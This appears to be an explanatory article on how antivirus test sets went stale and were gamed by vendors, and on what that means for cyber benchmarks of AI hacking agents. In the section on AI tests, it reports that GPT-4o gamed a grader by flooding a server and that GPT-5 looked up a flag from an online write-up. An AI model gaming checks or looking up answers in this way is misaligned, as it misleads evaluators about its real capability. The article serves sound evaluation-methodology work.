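# Antivirus test sets that went stale, and what they show about cyber benchmarks for AI agents

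## How are antivirus products and AI hacking agents scored?

Antivirus software looks for malware (viruses, ransomware and other hostile programs) on a computer and blocks or removes it. Few buyers can safely test it themselves, so they rely on laboratories that run each product against a collection of malware and publish the share it catches. Evaluators now test AI agents (language models that run in a loop with tools such as a command line) in a similar way. They give an agent a set of hacking tasks and publish the share it solves, as a guide to how much the model would help an attacker or a defender.

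Testers score both antivirus products and AI hacking agents on a finite set of test items, and those items become outdated. Antivirus testers have faced this problem since the 1990s, when the WildList, a monthly list of viruses that researchers had reported as spreading, became their standard test set. People who build tests for AI agents encountered it much later.

### Antivirus tests

A signature is a pattern, such as a sequence of bytes, that identifies one known piece or family of malware. A vendor normally needs a copy of the malware to write one, so signatures work best on known samples, meaning malware that the vendor could have obtained before the test. Heuristic detection relies on general features or behaviour, such as a program that starts encrypting every document on the disk. It can catch malware that nobody has seen before, but it makes more mistakes. For example, a backup tool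 also rewrites many files, and a product that blocks it has produced a false positive, or false alarm.

A laboratory often cannot tell from outside which method a product used to catch a sample, but it can choose whether to run the malware. In a static test the product only inspects files, while in a dynamic test the malware runs and the product may stop it based on its behaviour. The best-known static test is VB100, a certificate from the British company Virus Bulletin, which acknowledges in its *VB100 FAQs* that a static test leaves out several layers of protection. Criminals repackage the same malware in vast numbers of forms, and a product that misses a new form may still catch the malware once it unpacks and runs.

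The basic measure is the detection rate, which is the share of malicious samples that a product catches. A product that catches 1,455 of 1,500 malicious files has a detection rate of 97%. A product could score 100% by flagging every file, so testers also run each product on a set of clean files. Under version 1.4 of Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Methodology*, since replaced by version 1.7, the malware set generally held 1,000 to 2,000 recent Windows samples and the clean set 100,000 legitimate files. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 for vendors* gives the current pass mark as at least 75% detection and at most 0.05% false positives, which is 50 files in 100,000. The product above would earn an A for its 97% under the version 1.4 grades, but it would still fail if it raised 60 false alarms. The clean set has to be large because false positives are so rare that a set of 100 files would usually produce none.

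AV-TEST, in Magdeburg, Germany, tests whole products under conditions closer to ordinary use. In the first stage of its *Test Modules under Windows*, testers open a website or e-mail carrying malware that the institute found within the past 24 hours, and check whether the product stops the attack at any point, from the web address to the running program. In the second stage, the product scans widespread malware from the previous four weeks, and testers then run whatever it missed. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, also runs a live test. When a product asks the user for a decision, the testers always let the program run. If the worst answer would compromise the machine, AV-Comparatives counts the case as "user-dependent" rather than protected, under its *Real-World Protection Test Methodology*.

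Vendors pay for much of this testing. They enter VB100 voluntarily, pay to take part, and are tested every quarter by default, according to the test plan Virus Bulletin (2025) filed in December. AV-Comparatives' *Funding* lists public money from the European Union and the Tyrol, and free entry to its public test series, but vendors may pay for feedback and for the right to use its logos. AV-TEST gives private users its results for free and lets manufacturers use its certificates in their marketing for 12 months. AV-Comparatives' *Fee structure* describes payment for services as common practice among all the major testers.

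Virus Bulletin has an obvious conflict of interest, and its reply that its ethics always prevail is only an assurance. Its publication rules are easier to check. A vendor cannot withdraw from a public test because the result is bad, or turn a flattering private test into a public one. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) also audits the tests, although its members include vendors as well as laboratories.

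The information vendors receive after a test does more to age the test set than the fees they pay. After each VB100 test, Virus Bulletin sends the vendor a digital fingerprint of every sample its product missed, up to a cap, and supplies some of the files on request. AV-TEST shares all its samples and logs with the vendors it has tested, according to its chief technology officer in AMTSO's *Interview with Maik Morgenstern at AV-Test*. This lets vendors dispute errors and close gaps, but it also means they know the samples as soon as the test is over. A laboratory that reused the set next quarter would mostly measure whether vendors had acted on what they were sent. Virus Bulletin changes its malware from test to test, and if troubleshooting exposes samples early, it may postpone the test until it has a set with samples the vendor does not know.

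### Tests for AI agents

An AI agent works in a loop. The language model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. This continues until the agent submits an answer or runs out of steps, time or money. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* breaks a typical test into four parts: a vulnerable target inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), the information the agent receives at the start, its tools, and a grader that checks the result.

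Many tasks for AI hacking agents come from capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, in which solving a challenge reveals a secret string, the flag. One challenge on Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* page supplies a short program that encrypted the flag and the encrypted output. The program uses RSA, which is secure only if nobody can recover two large prime numbers, p and q, from their product n. In this challenge, some digits of both primes have leaked. An agent can work out the rest from right to left, because the last digits of p and q determine the last digit of n, their last two digits determine its last two, and so on. The leaked digits rule out most wrong guesses. Once the agent has p and q, it computes the private key, decrypts the output and submits the flag. The grader awards 1 if the submission matches the stored flag and 0 if it doesn't.

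This kind of grader checks only the submitted string, not how the agent obtained it. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent may carry out the intended attack, read a flag that someone left exposed, recall a public solution, retrieve a write-up (a published explanation of how to solve the challenge) or guess. The grader counts each of these as one solve.

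Other tasks start from a flaw in real software. Publicly disclosed vulnerabilities are listed in a catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Benchmark builders choose an entry, install the vulnerable version of the program in a sandbox and write a check that an exploit works. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes one such benchmark in which the agent must cause a specific effect on a server, such as creating a particular file, and the scoring system keeps checking whether the effect has occurred. For memory errors in C and C++ programs, the agent can instead be required to submit an input that crashes the vulnerable version but runs cleanly on the repaired one. An input that crashes both has probably hit a different bug.

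The task's difficulty depends heavily on what information the agent gets at the start. In a "zero-day" setting, the agent must find the flaw without a description of it. In a "one-day" setting, it gets a description of the flaw or the fix, much as an attacker would after a public announcement.

Such checks can fail even when a benchmark is new. In one task CAISI describes, GPT-4o was supposed to trap a server in an infinite loop by sending it a specially built request. The model instead flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader recorded a success. CAISI calls this grader gaming, and fixing it requires a better grader regardless of the task's age.

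Agents also differ from antivirus products in how many chances they get. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same agent can fail a task on one run and solve it on the next. Evaluators therefore report pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. Take an invented agent that makes three attempts at each of four challenges:

| Challenge | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | pass@1 | pass@3 |
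|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | solved | solved | solved | 1 | 1 |
| B | failed | solved | failed | 1/3 | 1 |
| C | failed | failed | solved | 1/3 | 1 |
| D | failed | failed | failed | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | | 42% | 75% |

Both columns cover the same agent and the same runs, but the headline figure is 42% in one and 75% in the other. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the usual estimate of pass@k for that task is 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two successes in ten attempts, pass@1 is 20% and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

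Pass@1 is more useful to someone who wants a dependable assistant, while an attacker who can easily retry needs only one success. The two measures should never be ranked together, but published benchmarks differ in which they use. Among those Yan describes, one allowed a single attempt per task and another took the best of eight. Spending limits also matter. Milner and colleagues capped the model's cost at $3 per attempt and counted any attempt that went over as a failure.

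### How a score loses its meaning

Suppose an agent solved 30% of a fixed set of challenges last year, and its successor solves 60% of them today. Greater skill could explain the rise, but so could several faults in the test. Each fault needs a different fix, and a tester who applies the wrong fix will get a score that looks up to date but is still misleading.

In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) classify leaks of benchmark answers by the remedy each one defeats, and argue that a private test set stops only one of their five types. Even if a tester writes a new task about a real vulnerability and keeps it private, the model may already have read the public report the task is based on.

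Contamination here means that a model's training data includes test items or their solutions. For example, a competitor may post a write-up containing the flag after a contest ends, and a later model may train on it. *AICrypto* (2025), a cryptography benchmark, names the release of official solutions as the main contamination risk for its CTF challenges. Exposure does not prove that a score is too high, since a model can train on a solution and still fail the task. Benchmarks can avoid contamination by using material the model cannot have learned from. This can be tasks whose content is newer than the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contains little or nothing, or a held-out set that the model's makers have never received and whose sources are not public.

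Answer lookup happens during the test itself. In one CAISI transcript, GPT-5 downloaded an online write-up from the command line, searched it for the opening letters of that contest's flags, and submitted what it found. Lookup works on any task with a solution online, even one published after the model's release, so new tasks give no lasting protection. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) grades the problem in three levels, from search results that reveal only the benchmark's name to pages that contain both the question and its answer. Cutting off internet access prevents online lookup, but the sandbox may also contain the answer. CAISI found that agents had discovered a solution string in a configuration file. Evaluators therefore also have to clean the environment and read the transcripts. These steps don't remove anything the model has memorized, so lookup and contamination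 need separate treatment.

Tuning means changing a system so that it does better on a known test, whether or not it does better elsewhere. In 2008 eWeek complained that vendors still had to detect W95/Dupator.1503, a Windows 95 virus, because missing it would hurt their marketing, even though detecting it did almost nothing for customers. Developers can also tune an AI agent, without seeing any leaked answers, by adjusting its instructions and tools until it handles CTF puzzles smoothly. Keeping test items secret and replacing them regularly makes it harder to tune to particular items, but does little to prevent tuning to a style of task, because an agent tuned for CTF puzzles will also do well on new ones. Countering that kind of tuning requires a different kind of task.

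Drift occurs when real threats change, even though the system and the test may both stay the same. Malware families change over the years, so a sample from an old outbreak can poorly represent the current version of the same family. Deciding which threats are current also takes work, and Morgenstern says that no tester or vendor has a complete picture of the threats in circulation. Held-out test sets drift as fast as public ones. Testers can correct for drift by sampling real threats again, but this year's score and last year's then measure somewhat different things.

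Some test items stop working. The same Windows 95 virus almost certainly could not run on Windows XP or Vista, the systems for which vendors were by then seeking certification. A product can still earn credit for a dead sample in a static test, because it only has to recognise the file. In an AI benchmark, broken items usually lower scores instead, because every agent fails a task if its target server no longer starts. Benchmarks therefore need maintenance, such as running a reference exploit before each round to confirm that the task is still solvable. Keeping tasks working can interfere with other repairs. CAISI once left the internet open on a coding benchmark so that agents could install the software the tasks needed, and agents used the connection to look up how other people had fixed the bugs.

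A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems. iTnews' *Latest VB100 malware test brings good news* reports that when Virus Bulletin tested 22 products on the 64-bit edition of Windows Vista, every product detected all 100 malicious samples, and the two that failed had one false positive each. Perfect scores may come from tuning or from known samples, but they may also be deserved. In that case, new samples of the same difficulty will produce perfect scores again, and the tester needs harder ones.

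## How did antivirus products come to score 100% on known samples?

Antivirus vendors reached 100% mostly by ordinary work. The main certification tests drew on the WildList, and vendors could read the list and obtain most of its viruses before a test, so they made sure their products detected them all. Some vendors also adapted their products to the tests in ways that did little for customers, and in 2015 three laboratories took awards away from two companies for doing so.

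### How a virus reached the test

The antivirus researcher Joe Wells started the WildList in 1993 to establish which viruses were infecting real computers. Researchers already knew of thousands of viruses, but only a few seemed to be doing so. The list appealed to testers because a customer gains more from a product that stops the viruses in circulation than from one that recognises specimens in a researcher's collection. According to *The WildList* (Wells, 1999), ICSA, Virus Bulletin and Secure Computing were all certifying products against the list by the end of the decade.

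Bontchev's critical paper *The WildList*, which appeared the same year, describes in detail how a virus got onto the list. Bontchev worked for the Icelandic vendor FRISK and was also one of the volunteers who reported viruses to the list.

The process began when a user reported an infection to an antivirus vendor. If the user also sent a copy of the virus, a volunteer reporter, usually a vendor's employee, forwarded it with a monthly report to the WildList Organization, which had taken over the list from Wells. The organization accepted no report without a sample. Once two reporters had sent in the same virus, it went into the first part of the list. A virus with only one reporter went into the second part, which the certification tests ignored. The two-reporter rule kept flukes out of the first part and made it harder for a vendor to plant an obscure virus there that only its own product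 could catch.

Users rarely report a virus that their software removes without trouble. Alan Solomon, the developer of Dr Solomon's antivirus software, once showed this with a virus called Cascade. Hardly anyone was reporting Cascade any more, and researchers suggested that it had died out. Solomon then released a version of his product that could no longer remove it, and the reports started again.

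Bontchev had an unusual chance to measure these losses with a virus called Groov, which uploaded a small file to FRISK's server whenever it copied itself on a Windows 98 machine. He concluded from several hundred thousand uploads that Groov had infected tens of thousands of computers, but FRISK received only two reports of it that came with a sample. Groov still got onto the list, so one of the organization's directors argued that under-reporting did not matter much. Bontchev replied that a virus with only thousands of infections might have produced no usable reports.

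Vendors could easily get the listed viruses, because most reporters worked for vendors and vendors exchanged samples with one another. The organization also shared a collection called WildCore with the industry, which contained the samples behind the first part of the list. In 2010 the antivirus researchers Harley and Lee included participants' access to the samples the tests relied on among the common objections to WildList testing.

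Access to the samples was uneven, at least in the early years. In 1999 the organization gave them only to a small circle of people it trusted, and other testers had to assemble their own sets from the names on the list, which were sometimes vague. FRISK's product once lost marks in a Virus Bulletin review for missing a virus called One_Half. The product detected the variant on the list, but Virus Bulletin had used a different one that was new to FRISK.

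To earn the VB100 award, a product had to detect every WildList sample and raise no false alarms on a set of clean files. In the round described in *Latest VB100 announced* (2008), Virus Bulletin called for entries on 20 August, froze its test set on 29 August using the latest WildList available that day, and gave vendors until 2 September to submit their products. If that list came out with the usual delay of about 40 days, it was June's, published in early August. Vendors would have had about three weeks to check their products against it, and the newest viruses in the set would have been two months old.

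As well as scanning the shared files, Virus Bulletin's testers let complex viruses replicate to produce fresh infected files, and they left out any virus they could not get to replicate. Some viruses change their code with every copy, so a signature that matches one file may miss the next. A product could therefore fail on a virus that its vendor had already analysed, but the vendor knew in advance which viruses to prepare for.

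By 1999, Bontchev pointed out, most products in Virus Bulletin's reviews scored about the same, close to 100%. The list held only two or three hundred viruses, while researchers knew of more than 43,000. One major vendor had announced that it would concentrate on the listed viruses and treat the rest as secondary. Bontchev called this effect of the list a "quality equalizer", because buyers could no longer tell from the scores which product was better. In January 2000, Virus Bulletin also wrote that detection rates distinguished less between products because most of the major ones performed about equally well.

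The unlisted viruses could still do damage. One of FRISK's American customers had 3,500 workstations infected after somebody downloaded a Russian virus from a virus-exchange site to test antivirus software and accidentally released it. The virus was not widespread anywhere in the United States at the time, and none of the company's antivirus products detected it.

### A short list that came out late

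By 2007 the WildList covered a small part of the malware problem. In *The WildList is Dead, Long Live the WildList!*, Marx and Dessmann (2007) compared it with the malware arriving at their own laboratory, AV-TEST. The list gained an average of 13 samples a month between October 1995 and May 2007. Additions fell from an average of 36 a month in 2005 to 20 a month in the first five months of 2007. AV-TEST was by then receiving about 225,000 new malware files a month, up from about 10,000 at the end of 2004.

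These figures count different things. Marx and Dessmann acknowledge that there were far fewer malware families than files, because criminals kept repacking the same programs. The list also included only programs that copy themselves, such as viruses, worms and some bots. By 2007 criminals had largely switched to Trojan horses, which do not copy themselves, and used them to steal banking passwords. The vendor Panda classified 83% of new malware in the first half of that year as Trojans and 8% as worms. Marx and Dessmann concede that the list was short partly because self-replicating malware was declining. But buyers could not tell from a perfect score on it how well a product detected Trojans.

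Very few people sent in reports for the list. The May 2007 issue named 84 reporters, but only 11 of them had something to report. In October 1995, nine of 33 were active. Marx and Dessmann blame much of this on the procedure. Reporters had to wait for a form, fill it in by hand and return it quickly, and nobody could stand in for a colleague who was ill or on holiday.

Most of the reporters worked for antivirus companies, and only 10–15% appeared to be independent. Marx and Dessmann suggest that a vendor's employee would most likely report only viruses that the vendor's product could already detect, since the product might later lose its certificate for missing any others. They call this "pure speculation". If it were true, some of the perfect scores would have come from keeping the hardest viruses out of the test.

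Bontchev had described a case that supports the same conclusion. A virus called ColdApe sent a taunting e-mail to Nick FitzGerald, then the editor of Virus Bulletin, each time it replicated, so FitzGerald knew of hundreds of infected sites. Many of the victims were customers of Network Associates or Symantec, which had several WildList reporters between them. Yet after nearly 15 weeks, according to the WildList Organization, no other reporter had mentioned the virus. Bontchev took this as a sign that some vendors avoided reporting viruses that their current products missed. Neglect could also explain the lack of reports, since there were hardly any usable reports of Groov either, and nobody had a motive to hide that virus.

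The samples were also old by the time products were tested on them. The organization published the list for May 2007 about 40 days after the end of the month, by which time a virus that had appeared in early May was about 70 days old. Many testers waited even longer and used a list that was three months old. According to one report that Marx and Dessmann quote, the delay was meant "to give AV companies time for adding detection of all samples". Some samples could therefore be five months old before any product was tested on them, while vendors were issuing updates every few hours.

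Marx and Dessmann instead proposed checking how a product had performed at the end of the reporting month, before the list existed. That would show whether the product had protected users while the viruses were spreading. This check is a version of the retrospective test, in which the tester freezes the product on one date and scores it on malware that appeared later.

AV-TEST ran a rival kind of test with much larger collections, so its staff had some reason to stress the list's faults. But their counts of additions, reporters and delays come from the published lists, so anyone could check them. The company that owned the list also had an interest, because it sold certificates based on the list. Marx and Dessmann point out that an easier test lets more products pass and so brings in more money.

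### The dispute over the VB100

In May 2007 antivirus researchers and testers met in Reykjavik to discuss improving testing. Abrams (2007), who worked for the vendor ESET, reports in *AV industry comments on anti-malware testing* that almost all of them agreed the WildList was no longer useful for measuring how well a product protects its users. ICSA Labs, which had the same owner as the list and so was among the parties with the most at stake, did not attend.

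Myles Jordan of Microsoft told the workshop that the industry clung to the WildList because the tests were easy to pass. John Hawes, Virus Bulletin's technical consultant, asked in reply why some products in every review missed WildList samples. He had reason to ask, since eWeek reported that 17 of 37 products failed to earn the award in one 2008 round on Windows Vista, including products from McAfee, Sophos and Trend Micro.

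AV-Comparatives' *The “undead” WildList* gives several reasons why products failed WildList tests. Testers made mistakes, and products had temporary bugs. Some vendors did not receive the WildCore samples, and the list still contained very old threats, such as viruses that infect a disk's boot sector. A product could also detect every sample and fail because of a false positive, as six of the 20 products did in a round described in iTnews' *Trend Micro fails anti-malware test*. Three of the six were from Trend Micro, and all three had flagged a Microsoft development tool as spyware.

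The strict pass mark would also have produced many failures, even among products that detected almost everything. The April 2008 list contained 678 samples. If a product had a 99.9% chance of detecting each sample, independently of the others, its chance of detecting all of them would be 0.999^678, or about 51%. It would fail almost half of its rounds, although it would miss fewer than one sample per round on average. Jordan and Hawes could therefore both be right, since any vendor with the samples could easily get close to 100% but needed to take care to score exactly 100% every time.

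In the next issue of Virus Bulletin's magazine, Mary Landesman of About.com defended the list in *The wild WildList* (Landesman, 2007). She conceded that it left out Trojans, that it could miss regional outbreaks and that malware which products handled easily was likely to go under-reported. But criminals had begun to sell fake antivirus programs, which frighten people with invented infections and charge for removing them. Landesman argued that without a widely accepted standard, ordinary buyers could not tell these programs from real ones. To score well, a vendor had to join the industry's exchange of samples, which a fraudster could not easily do. This is a good argument for the list as an entry requirement, but it also implies that a high score reflected a vendor's access to samples rather than its ability to catch new malware.

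The dispute became public in June 2008, when Trend Micro said it would withdraw from the VB100. Its technology chief, Raimund Genes, explained why in The Register's *Trend withdraws from 'irrelevant' VB100 anti-virus test* (2008). Genes said that Virus Bulletin tested without an internet connection and so measured only pattern matching, which was by then one of several parts of protection. He also complained that vendors had to keep old signatures in their products just to do well in the test, which slowed the products down. He thought AV-TEST gave a better indication because nobody scored 100% in its tests.

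Trend Micro had recently done badly in the VB100, but Genes denied that this was the reason for leaving. The timing is suspicious, and a false alarm on a Microsoft tool has nothing to do with stale samples, but people with no failed product to defend made the same criticism. Andreas Marx of AV-TEST told The Register that the list's 678 samples were fewer than the laboratory received in an average hour. Seltzer (2008), in *The Anti-Malware Certification Problem*, went through the April list and found many mail worms from 2004, one from 2002 and a Windows 95 virus from 2000. He found no variant of the Storm worm, which he regarded as the only real outbreak of the previous few years.

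Panda was the only vendor besides Trend Micro to stay away, according to SC Magazine's *Trend Micro to boycott security tests*, while Symantec, Microsoft, McAfee and 34 others still took part. Genes said other companies agreed with the criticism but were afraid to give up the credibility the award brought them. Doctor Web, a regular participant, praised the tests as transparent and accurate in its *Statement on Virus Bulletin comparative reviews*, but said they had failed to keep up with malware and could no longer show how good a product was. Symantec defended the list as still valid, and its spokesman said in iTnews' *Symantec pledges support to VB100 tests* that customers needed third-party validation.

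Hawes (2008) replied for Virus Bulletin in July with *A commitment to quality and reliability*, which described the list as a limited subset of malware that nobody could dispute, with a carefully checked master sample for each item. The VB100 did not rank products, and Virus Bulletin had never claimed it showed that a product could detect all malware. Hawes expected products to pass because vendors shared so much with one another that "nothing on the list should be new to vendors". He thought a single pass or failure meant little, but a steady record over the years showed that a vendor was competent and reliable.

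On this point Hawes largely agreed with Bontchev, who had argued in 1999 that a failure exposes a bad product but that a pass makes a product only "worth considering". Vendors, however, printed the award on their boxes and websites without explaining this to buyers. Hawes defended the test as a minimum standard, but by 2008 a reasonable minimum would have included detecting the Trojans that caused most of the trouble. He said Virus Bulletin was already hiring people to build a broader and more current collection.

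### Tuning and deception

A vendor that adds detection for every virus on a public list is doing legitimate work, even if its aim is to win the award. Every customer gets the same detection, and some of the old viruses were still a threat. According to Microsoft's figures, variants of Netsky, a mail worm several years old, were among the most active e-mail threats in 2007.

Tuning is harder to defend. In the worst cases, the vendor also deceives the tester by presenting a product that behaves differently from the one its customers run. It therefore matters whether customers received the same product as the laboratory and whether the tuning helped them.

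In April 1997 McAfee accused its rival Dr Solomon's of building a "cheat mode" into its scanner. In a Virus Bulletin (1997) editorial, technical editor Jakub Kaminski explained that the scanner looked for known viruses by default, but switched to heuristic detection once it had found eleven uniquely infected files. An undocumented option could prevent the switch.

McAfee said it knew of no customer with that many different infections on one system, and concluded that Dr Solomon's had designed the feature for reviewers. A reviewer scans a large virus collection in one go, so the scanner would soon change modes and catch viruses it had no signature for. It would not change modes for a customer with one new virus on an otherwise clean machine. McAfee argued that the feature also cast doubt on the product's speed results. Heuristic analysis takes extra time, so a reviewer who timed the scanner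 on clean files would have measured the faster mode, while the detection rate came from the slower one.

Dr Solomon's replied that the scanner was responding sensibly to a heavily infested computer, and that any user could switch on heuristic detection manually at any time. Kaminski thought the design was obviously more useful in reviews than in real life, but he found it silly to condemn a method that detects more viruses.

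The case is closer to tuning than to deception, because customers got the same program as reviewers and the feature did something useful when it ran. But it was triggered by a condition that occurred mainly in tests, and it was undocumented, which made it hard for reviewers to notice. The scores were accurate for a machine with a dozen different viruses but too high for almost any other machine. A reviewer could have exposed the difference by scanning the viruses one at a time.

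Qihoo 360, a large Chinese vendor, went further in 2015. AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin revoked every award they had given it that year and explained why in a joint statement, quoted at length in Graham Cluley's *Revealed*. Qihoo's product contained four detection engines, including one from the Romanian company Bitdefender and Qihoo's own, QVM. Every version Qihoo submitted for testing had the Bitdefender engine on and QVM off. As far as the laboratories could determine, these settings were reversed in the versions generally available in Qihoo's main markets. Users could change them, but most people keep the defaults, which is why most tests use them.

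The laboratories said the customers' configuration would give considerably less protection and more false alarms. Qihoo had also adjusted other settings for the tests, such as by directing the product's online lookups to servers closer to the laboratories. Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences* reported that before the scandal, Qihoo's domestic product had tied with Bitdefender and Kaspersky for first place in AV-TEST's latest Windows 8.1 ranking.

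Qihoo denied any manipulation. It said it had declared the configuration when it submitted the product and that the laboratories had confirmed it (He, 2015, *Qihoo 360 says to quit test amid AV-C's cheating accusations*). It kept the third-party engine off in the public version because most of its users had less powerful machines, and turned it on to suit laboratory conditions. Qihoo also argued that the tests reflected the habits of Western users and counted as malware some add-ons that were popular and harmless in China. It said all Chinese vendors modified their domestic products for foreign laboratories. It then withdrew from the three laboratories' tests (South China Morning Post, *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*).

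The two sides contradict each other about disclosure. The laboratories said that Qihoo confirmed the difference only after several requests for specific information about its engines. Whether Qihoo deceived the testers depends on which account is right. Either way, the scores misled buyers, because they came from a configuration that most customers were not running.

Later results suggest that the choice of engine could make a large difference. AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360 Total Security (Default Engine)* reports that in October 2017 the product scored 1 out of 6 for protection with its default engine and 4 with the Avira and Bitdefender engines on. It scored 5.5 for performance both times, so the extra engines did not lower its score for speed on AV-TEST's machines, though they might have slowed less powerful home computers more. This was a different Qihoo product from the one in the dispute, and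 it was tested more than two years later.

Qihoo accused its Chinese rivals Baidu and Tencent of similar behaviour. The laboratories at first accepted both companies' explanations, but within a week they penalised Tencent for a different practice. John Hawes explained in The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015) that Tencent's product skipped the files and applications that AV-TEST used to measure how much a product slows a computer. When the testers changed the applications, Tencent's list of exceptions appeared to change too. Hawes thought the testers could hardly keep their choices secret, because every copy of the software sent data back to Tencent.

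Tencent included these exceptions in all its recent public versions, so customers and testers received the same product. But the laboratories found that the exceptions barely helped ordinary users and could weaken their protection, since an attacker might give malware one of the exempted names. This is a clear case of tuning, and it shows that testing the public version of a product does not prevent it.

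The tests may be partly to blame. In a comment on Cluley's *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests*, "drsolly", who claimed to have developed antivirus software 25 years earlier, argued that testers who always use the same file names invite this kind of trick and could stop it by renaming the files at random. The commenter also said that testers should obtain products as customers do, not from the vendor. The advice about file names is sound and easy to follow. Downloading the product as a customer would have been less reliable against Qihoo, because the laboratories had found the test configuration even in versions on ostensibly public parts of its websites.

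### Copied detections

Some vendors also improved their scores by copying their competitors' detections. Many testers in the 2000s used collections of hundreds of thousands of files, too many to examine individually, so they often decided whether a file was malicious by counting how many antivirus products flagged it. A vendor whose product correctly ignored a harmless file would lose a point if enough competitors had flagged it by mistake, and the easiest way to avoid this was to copy them. Marx and Dessmann noted in 2007 that quite a few companies added detections without analysing the file, as long as enough other scanners detected it.

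A German computer magazine tested this in 2009. It created a harmless file, asked the Russian vendor Kaspersky to flag it as malicious, and uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many products and passes samples on to vendors. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file.

Kaspersky then ran a larger version of the experiment, described in Securelist's *On the way to better testing*. It created 20 harmless files, added fake detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. After ten days, up to 14 other vendors were flagging the ten files. Kaspersky admitted that its own detections sometimes followed other companies' verdicts, and blamed this copying on magazines that ordered cheap tests with impressive numbers of samples.

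ESET's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) disputed how much the experiment proved. Several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files, and one had only marked them as suspicious in its online scanner. Some products may have reacted to general features of the files. A simple program made later with the same compiler and settings also set off at least two scanners, which suggests that some vendors had written a rule for the compiler's output. Kaspersky had kept ten files without fake detections, which could have served as a control, but it did not report how other vendors treated them. The experiment therefore shows that false detections can spread quickly, but not how many of the 14 vendors had copied blindly.

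ESET also disagreed with Kaspersky about the remedy. Kaspersky hoped that dynamic tests, which run the malware, would solve the problem, while ESET wanted testers to check that their samples were malicious, whichever kind of test they used. Researchers from the two companies soon published a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, recommending dynamic tests with small sets of properly checked samples. They also said that better tests would let vendors spend less time detecting samples that did not belong in a test set and more time on real threats.

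Unchecked samples could distort scores substantially. *AV Testing Exposed*, a 2010 paper by Košinár, Malcho and colleagues at ESET, reported that the share of unsuitable files in test collections was often 10% or more. If 10% of the files in a set are harmless, a product that catches all the real malware and correctly ignores the rest scores 90%, while one that flags everything scores 100%. Testers generally left it to vendors to object to individual files, so a vendor had to choose between disputing the files one by one and adding detections for them.

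The WildList had largely avoided this problem because the organization checked every sample by hand. But checking by hand is slow, which keeps test sets small and makes small differences between products meaningless. Košinár and colleagues simulated a product that detects 97% of a million malicious files. In random draws of 1,000 files, the standard deviation of its score was 0.54 percentage points, so about 95% of draws would put the score between 95.9% and 98.1%. With 100,000 files, the range would shrink to 96.9–97.1%, but no laboratory could check that many samples by hand.

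## What happened when products were tested on malware newer than themselves?

Detection rates fell, sometimes by more than 40 percentage points. In August 2011 AV-Comparatives stopped updating twelve products that had caught 92–99.7% of recent malware when up to date. Without updates, the products caught only 41–68% of the malware that appeared over the following week. Virus Bulletin measured a similar fall in June 2017, but a much smaller one eight months later. Both laboratories also disconnected the outdated products from the internet, which may explain part of the fall.

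### Freezing the product

A retrospective test measures how often a product catches malware that its vendor has not yet seen, through heuristic detection or an older signature that happens to match. The tester updates the product, blocks further updates and spends the next few days collecting malware that appears for the first time. The tester then checks the samples and scans them with the frozen product. Even a vendor that knows the date and method in advance cannot prepare for particular files.

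AV-Comparatives froze the products on 12 August for its *Retrospective / Proactive Test August 2011* (2011) and ran a static test with 9,003 samples that appeared between 13 and 20 August. The same products had just taken part in its *File Detection Test August 2011* (2011), which used 206,043 samples from the preceding weeks and months. In that test, the products had an internet connection, and AV-Comparatives also counted their false alarms.

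| Product | Updated and online | Frozen and offline | False alarms (updated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qihoo | 99.5% | 67.6% | 25 |
| G DATA | 99.7% | 64.0% | 14 |
| Avira | 99.5% | 62.4% | 11 |
| ESET | 97.3% | 61.6% | 3 |
| Trustport | 99.6% | 61.3% | 59 |
| Kaspersky | 98.3% | 60.1% | 1 |
| F-Secure | 98.5% | 57.5% | 6 |
| Bitdefender | 98.4% | 57.2% | 8 |
| eScan | 98.5% | 56.9% | 29 |
| Microsoft | 92.3% | 48.7% | 1 |
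| Avast | 97.3% | 46.1% | 10 |
| Panda | 99.3% | 41.4% | 1 |

With current updates, every product except Microsoft's scored within 2.4 points of the others. With updates frozen, the same eleven products' scores were spread over 26 points, so a buyer could again tell them apart. The order also changed, with Panda falling from the fifth-best score when updated to the worst when frozen.

The ranking looks different once false alarms are counted. Qihoo came first in the frozen test, but it had raised 25 false alarms in August. Kaspersky caught 7.5 points less of the new malware than Qihoo but had raised only one false alarm.

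The two detection columns also come from different samples. For the updated test, AV-Comparatives included more files from the more common malware families. For the frozen test, it avoided near-copies and used only malware that had become widespread within days. It noted that using only widespread malware could lower the scores, because malware that products already recognise is less likely to spread. A fairer comparison would have scanned the same files with the frozen products and again after updating them.

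Other rounds gave similar results. In AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Virus Comparative* (2010), 15 products frozen on 16 August 2010 caught between 37% and 62% of the malware that appeared from 17 to 24 August. That set was larger, at 23,237 samples, according to AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test August 2010* (2010). AV-Comparatives gave its highest grade to products that caught at least half of the new malware without many false alarms, so Symantec earned it with 51%.

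A year earlier, 16 products scanned more than 23,000 samples from a single week in August. Virus Bulletin's news item *AV-Comparatives releases latest retrospective figures* (2009) reports that eight of them earned the highest grade. Avira caught the most samples, but it and five other products lost a grade because of false alarms. With current updates, the same 16 products detected between 84.8% and 99.8% of nearly 1.6 million samples in AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test August 2009* (2009).

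### Virus Bulletin's RAP test

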